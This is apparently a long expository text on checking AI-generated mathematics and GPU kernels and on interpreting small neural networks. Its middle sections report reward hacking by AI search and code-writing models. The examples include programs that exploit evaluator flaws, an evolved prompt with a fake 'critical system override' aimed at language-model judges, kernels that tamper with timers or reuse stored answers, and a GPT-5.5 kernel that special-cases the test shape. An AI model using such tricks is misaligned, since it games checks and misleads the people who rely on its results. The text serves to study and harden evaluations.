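The most complete check in the study concerned Kakeya sets in three dimensions. These sets are drawn from a space of p³ points, where p is a prime number and each of the three coordinates is an integer from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic modulo p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find a small one.

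In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve found a construction for all primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Its size is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points, enough to contain a line in each of the 31 directions. The previous best bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified error proportional to p, so the improvement is small.

The evaluator had tested the program on many primes, but such tests cannot prove that a formula holds for every prime. Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a proof and the formula. They could compare the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean.

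Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. The author of a proof writes the theorem and every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A reader still has to trust the kernel and check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but doesn't have to trust the person or program that wrote the proof. Lean checks general mathematical arguments, much as a DRAT checker checks proofs of "unsatisfiable" answers.

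The formalisation worked because the proof was long but elementary, and Lean's library already contained everything it needed. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found another construction, but Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof to formalise. The proof also gave no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They noticed that, outside a three-dimensional part of the space, the construction matched a published one apart from a change of variables.

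For a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians simplified the idea by hand, added a probabilistic argument and replaced AlphaEvolve's construction with one that gave a better bound.

### Four evaluators with loopholes

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in how a problem was set up instead of solving the problem. They give four examples.

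The first arose in the initial problem they tried, which asks how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which approximates an area from the function's values at a limited number of points. The search always ended with a highly irregular function whose estimated score was impossibly high.

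The second problem is to find the smallest share of possible triangles that a large graph can contain, given its share of possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each plotted as a point with edge density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical axis. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area under them. But a straight line between two points can pass below the true minimum, which bulges upwards in places. For example, graphs exist with edge density 1/2 and no triangles, and with edge density 2/3 and triangle density 2/9. The line between these points gives a triangle density of 0.133 at edge density 0.6, where the true minimum is about 0.1415. AlphaEvolve placed its points to make the lines cut off as much area as possible in this way.

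Georgiev and colleagues noticed the flaw because the score was better than the proven optimum. They replaced the straight lines with proven bounds: the minimum never falls as edges are added, and it rises at most three times as fast as the edge density. No set of points could then score better than the true curve, and the search converged to the right answer.

In the other two cases, a cheap language model was part of the evaluator. One was a guessing game in which evolved programs could ask the model simple questions about a hidden function it had been given. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but some questions led it to repeat the formula, and the best programs obtained the formula as fast as possible. Restricting the replies to "yes" and "no" stopped this, although many of these one-word replies were wrong.

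The last case was a logic puzzle with three guards, one of whom always lies, and three doors hiding prizes of $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that in theory guarantee the $110, but they earned only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood them. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs included a claim that a "critical system override" required the guards to answer truthfully, and these earned the full $110. The evaluator therefore gave too low a score to a correct solution and a perfect score to a trick.

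### A test with gaps between its points

A simpler example shows how a test at separate points can fail. Suppose an evaluator must reject functions that are negative anywhere between 0 and 1, but tests them only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The function −sin²(10πx) is 0 at all eleven points, because 10πx is then a whole multiple of π. It is negative everywhere else, reaching −1 at x = 0.05. If the score rewards a low average, this function's average of −1/2 beats 0, the best possible for a function that obeys the rule. On a computer, rounding puts some of the tested values about 10⁻³⁰ below zero, but evaluators usually tolerate such small errors.

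Halving the distance between the test points exposes this function but not −sin²(20πx), and some similar function will pass on any evenly spaced grid. Random test points would expose both. But if a function is negative only on a stretch of length 0.001, a hundred random points will all miss that stretch about 90% of the time.

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Given a range of inputs, it returns a range guaranteed to contain all the outputs. When x lies between 0.04 and 0.06, 10πx lies between 0.4π and 0.6π, its sine lies between 0.95 and 1, and the function lies between −1 and −0.90. This proves that the function is negative throughout this range of x. To prove that another function is never negative between 0 and 1, the evaluator divides that interval into short pieces and shows that the lower end of the output range is at least 0 on every piece.

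A limit on the slope can also turn a finite test into a proof. If the slope never exceeds L in size, then between two test points a distance h apart, a function can fall at most Lh/2 below the average of its values at those points. For −sin²(10πx), L is 10π and h is 0.1, so the function could fall to −1.57 between test points where its value is 0, and the test does not prove that it obeys the rule. The repaired evaluator for triangles used a slope limit of 3 in a similar way.

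It sometimes helps to restrict the candidates instead. Georgiev and colleagues write that if they returned to their first problem, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The overlap between such a function and a shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so its extreme values occur at whole-step shifts, and calculating the overlap at those finitely many shifts covers all the others. AlphaEvolve improved every previous bound on the related problems where they used this restriction.

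An exact check is usually slower, so a search can use a quick evaluator first and an exact one later. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator using rounded numbers with a slower one using exact fractions. For the solid in the corridor, they estimate a volume of 1.84 but claim only the 1.81 they could establish rigorously.

### GPU kernels and the AI CUDA Engineer

A kernel is a small program that performs an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU). PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, comes with well-tuned kernels, and programmers can write their own in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU code. A faster kernel saves money every time a network runs, so researchers have used language models to write and evolve kernels.

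Evaluators use tests to judge whether these kernels are correct. Thirteen tests are enough for AlphaDev's routines for sorting three items, but a kernel does arithmetic on thousands or millions of numbers, so no short list of inputs covers every case. Rounding also makes a correct kernel's output differ slightly from PyTorch's, so the evaluator has to accept small differences. The popular benchmark KernelBench has 250 problems. It compares a kernel's output with PyTorch's on random inputs and reports how many times faster than PyTorch the kernel runs.

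In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to evolve GPU kernels, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Outsiders who examined and ran the published kernels soon found faults, and one tester measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company said it had closed many such loopholes and would revise its paper.

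*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a language model to write kernels, describes a flaw in KernelBench's evaluator, which ran PyTorch's version first and the new kernel immediately afterwards. The new kernel could then receive the same piece of memory for its output, with PyTorch's correct answer still in it. A kernel that computed a tenth of the output and wrote nothing to the rest would therefore pass and appear very fast. *Kevin* fixed this by running the new kernel first.

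Weak tests also let through kernels that are simply incorrect. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that KernelBench overstated the rate of correct kernels by 31%. In one kernel that passed, parallel threads could read one another's results before they were ready. KernelBench also did not vary the shape of the inputs, their layout in memory or the hardware.

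### How often kernels exploit the test

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from an automated system, or 14.5% of the total, after checks while the kernels ran and a review of their code by a language model. The most common exploits were:

| Exploit | What the kernel does | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | calculates with fewer digits, then converts the result back | 6.4% |
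| Altered timer | replaces the function that measures time | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | runs part of the calculation where the timer does not record it | 2.5% |
| Stored answers | saves results during the correctness check and reuses them during timing | 1.6% |

These figures include only the exploits that the checks caught. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collected 15 strategies for exploiting KernelBench from public reports, including Sakana AI's account of its failure. Eleven attack the code that measures speed and correctness, and the other four exploit the individual problems.

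*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that depends on the test inputs. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The standard test inputs were all positive, so ReLU did nothing to them. The language model GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed with a measured speed-up of 374 times.

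### Speed-ups before and after stricter tests

Zhang and colleagues made two changes to KernelBench. They added hidden tests that multiply the standard inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and they stopped counting kernels that fail any of them. They also compared the kernels with a faster PyTorch baseline that uses TF32, which the original benchmark had left off. TF32 is a number format with slightly lower precision that makes matrix multiplication up to eight times faster on recent Nvidia GPUs.

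GPT-5.5 was the best of the seven models they tested in May 2026. Its average speed-ups, counting the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts at each problem, were:

| Problems | Standard evaluation | Stricter evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.85 |
| All levels together | 1.43 | 0.88 |

A figure below 1 means the kernels are slower than PyTorch on average. None of the seven models reached 1 at any difficulty level. GPT-5.5's kernels were still faster than PyTorch on about half of the problems, so a user can benefit by timing each kernel and keeping only the faster ones.

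Most of the fall came from the fairer baseline rather than from catching metric gaming. On chains of operations, the new baseline reduced GPT-5.5's figure from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it by only 0.03 more. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they reduced the figure from 1.37 to 1.17. Comparing against PyTorch at its slower setting is misleading in the same way as evaluating independent-set networks without comparing them to the greedy rule.

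The two benchmarks also treat precision differently. *SOL-ExecBench* rejects kernels that compute at lower precision than the task requires, whereas *KernelBench-Verified* turns on a lower-precision format for PyTorch because practitioners routinely use it. Lowering precision can be a sensible optimization or a way to game the score, depending on the accuracy the user needs, so a benchmark has to specify the required accuracy in advance.

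### Cheating and the measurement of ability

Metric gaming can also make it unclear how capable a language model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR does not regard these figures as robust.

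The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three describe the same model. An evaluator can count a run with cheating as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success, and the estimated horizon rises in that order. None of these choices is clearly right, because the run does not show whether the model could have completed the task properly. The uncertainty is greatest for long tasks, because benchmarks contain few of them and a handful of disputed runs can change the estimate substantially.

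### Hidden tests and additional evaluators

Hidden tests catch only the shortcuts that their author has thought of. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposes the ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged. But if the standard inputs are all positive, none of the four test sets mixes positive and negative numbers. A kernel could then pass all four tests by checking only the first number, returning the whole input if that number is positive and zeros otherwise. It would be wrong on almost any realistic input, and random inputs with mixed signs would expose it.

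The search also must not use the tests that will evaluate its final program. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that selects its final program before running it on 32 inputs not used in the search. In the paper's own comparison, the system's average lead over the next best system was 0.12 points during development and 0.04 on the new inputs, though the two figures cover different sets of programs. On one task, a large gain during development became a deficit of 0.27 on the new inputs.

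For each problem, Bérczi ran about ten searches, each lasting a few hours to two days, and used their results to close loopholes in his evaluators between runs. The evaluators also relabelled each test case at random several times and typically kept the worst score, so a program could not succeed by exploiting an arbitrary choice of labels.

A second evaluator helps most when its measurements are closer to real use. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside the complete software that serves a language model, then measures the speed of the model's text output and the accuracy of its answers. A kernel that returns stored or unfinished results therefore makes the answers less accurate, and any work that its own timer misses still slows the output. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of processor, gives credit only if it can validate the output and attribute the measured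 time to the submitted kernel. Neither approach proves that a kernel is correct on inputs outside the tests.

### Formal proof and human reading

A formal proof covers every input, so it rules out the failures that tests miss. Such proofs are available mainly for mathematical results, and only if someone can supply one that Lean accepts. Guo and colleagues used Lean to check an inequality that holds in every dimension, and separately a counterexample with nine elements. They record what each check covers, so that a result computed for a few cases is not mistaken for a claim about all cases. Even with a proof that a kernel returns the right numbers, people would still have to measure its speed.

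People who study an evolved construction can catch errors that a correct evaluator cannot. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find sets of numbers modulo a prime with few distinct sums and few distinct products. For primes near a billion, its sets did slightly better than the standard construction, and the calculations were correct. When the mathematicians studied the construction, they concluded that the advantage came from the moderate size of the numbers and would disappear as the primes grew. The scores alone would have suggested a new result about all large primes.

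Reading a program or the object it produces is practical when it is short. The ReLU shortcut is obvious in the code, but few people could find a similar line among the 10,000 that language models added to an evolved SAT solver. Programs from search mode are also hard to read, as are some of the objects they produce. One of AlphaEvolve's record step functions has 50,000 steps and no visible pattern.

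A surprising score can also be correct. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly when a certain inequality about the roots of polynomials holds, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm this by searching for polynomials that violate it in all other cases. In some of those cases, AlphaEvolve found no violation. When they examined the polynomials it had found, they realized they had overlooked the condition that the roots must sum to zero. They had relied on examples in which all the roots are real and equally far from zero, which is impossible for an odd number of nonzero roots that sum to zero. They conjectured two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

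## Small networks whose algorithm has been recovered

Nobody can fully explain how POMO chooses a tour or how GraphCast forecasts a storm. But researchers have recovered most of the algorithm in a few smaller networks that do simpler tasks, and in one case they have used it to prove that the network is accurate.

### Adding angles on a circle

The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Adding hours on a clock is modular addition with p = 12. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 12.

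In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113. A transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, has an attention step that combines information from different positions in the input, weighting some more than others. The network received a and b as arbitrary symbols that did not indicate their size or order. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

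The trained network places each number on a circle. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then adds the two angles using the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A full turn of the circle brings a point back to where it started, so the network never has to calculate a remainder. It scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct, and returns the candidate with the highest score.

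For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8 and the answer is 1. With frequency 1, the score for c = 1 is cos(2π) = 1, and the scores for its neighbours 0 and 2 are cos(2π/7), or about 0.62. Adding the scores for more frequencies increases the lead of the right answer:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
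| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With p = 113 and only frequency 1, the right answer's score would exceed the next highest by only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, so a tiny error elsewhere in the network could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The weights that represent the 113 numbers contain substantial waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of these. The weights that turn the outputs of the last layer of neurons into scores consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies.

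A network could contain such patterns without using them, so Nanda and colleagues tested this one with ablations. They removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the effect on the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the sines and cosines of all five frequencies from the neurons' output raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27. Assigning every answer the same probability would give a loss of 4.73.

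Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but small parts of the network remain unexplained. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with one frequency, and the other 79 fit less well. These gaps don't cast doubt on the network's accuracy, which anyone can check by running it on all 12,769 pairs.

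The explanation was more useful for understanding how the network had learned. The network memorised its training pairs early but failed on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested versions of the network from earlier in training, keeping only the five frequencies in their scores. Performance under this restriction began to improve long before the full network's accuracy on new pairs did, so the algorithm had formed gradually. The sudden rise came when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers.

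Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the rise would come. A later theory treats grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising mechanisms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, this theory made successful predictions, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise loses the ability when it continues training on too little data.

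### Clock and pizza

Other networks appear to solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers with p = 59. They called the addition of angles the clock algorithm and described a previously unreported alternative, the pizza algorithm.

A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then finds the midpoint between the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. In general, pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find which line a midpoint is nearest to, much like finding the slice of pizza it falls in. This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily, whereas the clock algorithm requires multiplication.

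The pizza algorithm has a weakness when two numbers lie opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The score for each candidate shows the same weakness:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm's score is the clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next best answer under the clock algorithm. Under the pizza algorithm, the lead is 0.23 when a and b are 3 and 5, and 0.08 when they are 2 and 5, which are almost opposite each other on the circle.

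Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting a pizza network to one circle at a time. Its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the formula predicts, and to 32.8% overall. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Someone who knows the mechanism can therefore predict which inputs the network is most likely to get wrong, although the failures were severe only in the restricted network.

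Zhong and colleagues classed some networks as pizza and others as clock, though all had the same task and training data. The two groups differed mainly in whether the attention step gave both numbers a fixed weight or could learn to vary it. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another that gives the same answers.

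### Whether the networks really use different algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that all these networks use versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies support.

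McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. Their formula shows that for p = 113, six frequencies chosen at random have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.6. The networks they trained followed this pattern.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock algorithm "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined hundreds of networks, along with a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The published clock network had, in its first layer of neurons after attention, the disc-shaped pattern produced by adding two points on a circle, as the pizza algorithm does. Neurons in both kinds of network also tended to respond most strongly when a and b were close together.

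The two kinds of network still differ in some ways despite this result. Zhong and colleagues had measured how little the score of the correct answer depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. Their example pizza network had a value of 0.17 and their example clock network 0.85. Two networks can share a first step and a general strategy but still be weak on different inputs, so predicting failures requires the more detailed description.

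He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a more exact account of a simpler network without attention. Each neuron has one frequency and a phase φ, which sets where its wave starts. Its input weight for a number j follows cos(wj + φ), and its output weight for an answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ). For their theory, He and colleagues assume that neurons square their input. If the phases are evenly spread, the average contribution to the score of c is then

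½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

The first term is largest at the right answer, but the other two are largest at 2a and 2b, which are wrong unless a = b. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer is 1, which scores 1.25 when the terms are summed over all three frequencies. The candidates 6 and 3, which equal 2a and 2b modulo 7, score 0.38, and the other candidates score −0.50. He et al. describe the network as taking a majority vote among noisy neurons. The three terms simplify to cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the pizza formula with its extra factor squared.

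Similar waves appear in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the strength of the learned representation in a transformer but only about 75% in simpler networks.

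He et al. attribute each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights, which give one frequency a head start over the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work has not fully explained why training on this task produces waves at all.

A network can contain the right structure and still give wrong answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that got only 0.40% of sums right because their training data contained so many wrong answers. The researchers extracted the phases of the waves in these networks and used them to build idealised versions, which got 95.8% right. Someone who inspected only the waves in the weights could have concluded that the original networks could add.

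### Turning an explanation into a proof

Most tasks have too many possible inputs to test a network on all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove its accuracy with less computation than checking every input. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so they could also check every input and compare the accuracy established by shorter proofs with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

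These networks give larger numbers more attention and then copy the numbers that receive it. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 12, 9, 5, 3, the 12 therefore gets about 98% of the weight. The input 12, 11, 11, 11 is much harder, but the 12 still gets 53%, slightly more than the three 11s together.

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the network's weights, and the result is a lower bound on accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions. Some of the results were:

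| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the network separately, with a correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound parts of the network separately, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

A guarantee of 95.31% means that the network is proven to be correct on at least that share of inputs. It may also be correct on some or all of the other 4.69%.

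The second method uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To cover an input such as 12, 9, 7, 5, it checks inputs that combine the largest number, 12, and the last number, 5, with only 9s or only 7s. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on 12, 9, 7, 5. This method takes about four million times less computation than running every input and loses less than five percentage points.

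The second method reduces computation more for longer inputs. With ten numbers instead of four, there are more than 10^18 possible inputs, far too many to run. The second method's computation would increase only about sixfold, because it grows with the square of the input length.

Shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because they use the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose that on some inputs one part adds 0 to the right answer's lead and another adds 10, and on all other inputs the first adds 10 and the second adds 0. The lead is always 10, but a proof that uses each part's lowest value can guarantee only a lead of 0. The correction in the table accounts for some of these connections between parts and doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

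### How small unexplained errors add up

The networks of Gross and colleagues compute attention by multiplying four matrices. One simple pattern in the product, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so it approximates the whole product very well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting proof guaranteed almost nothing.

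For example, if a hundred independent errors are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total is usually about 10 in size, but it could be as large as 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it includes a reason why the errors can't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that neural networks often have no short reason of this kind. If so, the problem will be worse in larger networks, where errors pass through many more layers.

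A better explanation does allow a better proof. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a mechanism, since an inaccurate explanation leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof. It cites later applications of the method, including a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues of networks trained on group operations, a family that includes modular addition.

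The guarantees also cover only average accuracy when every input is equally likely. The networks copy numbers reliably only above about 7, which suggests that they are most likely to fail when all four numbers are smaller. Such inputs make up about 0.012% of the total, so they hardly affect the average, but they would be the only inputs for a user who compares only small numbers. A hand-designed algorithm that scans a list and keeps the largest number so far has a short proof of correctness for every input of every length.

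### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid with walls until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. In the worst case, deciding whether a level has a solution is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability.

Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games in 2019. It receives a picture of the board and chooses one move at a time. The network is recurrent, so it carries internal numbers over from one step to the next. It learned from rewards for solving levels, without being given the rules or a planning method. It solves more levels when it has extra computation before the first move, as one would expect of a solver that plans.

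*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to find plans inside the network and altered its moves by changing those plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. By comparison, probes of the routing network LEHD worked well only two or three steps ahead.

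*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then showed how the network stores and builds its plan. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of these, called path channels, the numbers represent future moves. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some path channels hold moves for about the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

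The network builds a plan in several ways at once:

- It marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
- Small grids of weights extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so the network prefers straight paths.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path. The same weights that extend paths can carry these negative numbers back along a blocked path and erase it, leaving room for another.
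- If a box could leave a square in two directions, the numbers for each direction reduce the other until only the stronger one remains.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. The network began with both paths, but after a few rounds of computation only the path that started downwards remained. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which the two directions compete, both paths stayed active.

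### Changing the plan and predicting failures

Several experiments confirm that the network uses the path channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from previous steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

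Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the network choose a different move by changing the values in particular channels. This worked in 86.3% of cases for channels about boxes and 53.2% for channels about the player's own path. Interventions based on earlier probes had worked in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the path. They say the probes had partly relied on channels that were correlated with the plan but did not affect the moves.

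The account helps explain why the network fails on large boards. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are short. On larger boards, a path must stay active over many more squares, and the weights that extend it may be too weak. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although one level does not show how reliable the altered network is on large boards.

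The mechanism also explains how the network can choose a path that is too long. Training penalised every move, but the path channels do not record the length of a path. The network usually picks the shorter of two paths because the shorter one connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer path. They regard the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. That description depends on treating the numbers in the path channels as the values the network assigns to different moves.

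### Comparison with A* search

A* is a standard hand-designed search algorithm. In Sokoban, it keeps a list of positions it could continue from. For each one, it adds the number of pushes already made to a lower bound on the number still needed, and it always continues from the one with the lowest total. One such bound is the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, because each push moves one box by one square.

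When A* reaches a solved position with the lowest total on the list, no other solution can take fewer pushes. If the list runs out, the level has no solution. These guarantees require a lot of computation, because the number of positions can grow exponentially with the number of boxes.

Like A*, the network extends partial paths and abandons bad ones, but it keeps no list of positions and does a fixed amount of computation before each move. It tends to choose short paths because they connect sooner, and it does not count pushes. It may therefore miss a solution or choose a longer one, so its failure on a level does not show that the level is impossible. A solution it finds is easy to check by replaying the moves.

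### How far these methods might extend

The networks in these studies are tiny compared with modern language models, but explaining them took a lot of work. Nanda and colleagues mention the "significant amounts of manual effort" in their analysis. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand and could not interpret 21 of them.

The tasks also helped, because people already knew good algorithms for modular addition and for finding the largest number, which gave researchers some idea of what to look for. Taufeeque and colleagues chose Sokoban because earlier studies had consistently found that this kind of network plans ahead. Nobody has a comparable idea of what a learned weather model should contain.

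Explanations of larger networks tend to apply to fewer inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues note that some detailed explanations of language models hold only for the prompt that researchers studied. An explanation based on the weights covers more inputs, but it may still fail on unfamiliar ones if it leaves out parts of the network that seemed unimportant during testing. Researchers would notice such a failure in modular addition because they can test every input.

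Partial automation gives some reason for optimism. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled channels automatically by measuring how well each one predicted later moves, and found the same kinds of path extension and competition in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Gross and colleagues wrote their proof methods once and ran them by computer on all 151 networks, then tested the approach on 604 more that took different numbers of inputs. People still had to work out each mechanism before a computer could look for it elsewhere, but they can recover mechanisms they don't already know. Zhong and colleagues recovered the pizza algorithm from a trained network before anyone had described it.

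## When it is reasonable to rely on a solver nobody understands

Nobody can explain a large weather model or an evolved SAT solver as fully as the small networks that do modular addition. People who want to use a solver they can't explain must decide what to accept in place of an explanation. Some writers accept no substitute when the stakes are high, while others are satisfied with good evidence of how the solver behaves. Users can also avoid having to trust an opaque solver by adding a fallback with a guarantee or checking each answer.

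### Interpretable models or better-performing ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that decisions that can seriously harm people, such as those about bail or medical treatment, call for models that are interpretable by design, such as a short list of rules. She objects to keeping a black box and adding a separate, simpler explanation of it. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong on some inputs, without the user being able to tell which. For example, the independent-set network LTFT usually makes the same choices as the greedy rule, but that description doesn't explain why it found much larger sets on one kind of graph.

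Rudin also disputes the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. The results on independent sets support her, because the hand-designed solver ReduMIS beat every network in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues. Weather is a harder case, because the closest thing to an interpretable alternative is a physics-based model, whose equations people chose. If a coastal authority insisted on using one such model, the IFS ensemble, its five-day cyclone track forecasts would be on average about 140 km less accurate than those of the learned model WeatherNext Cyclones.

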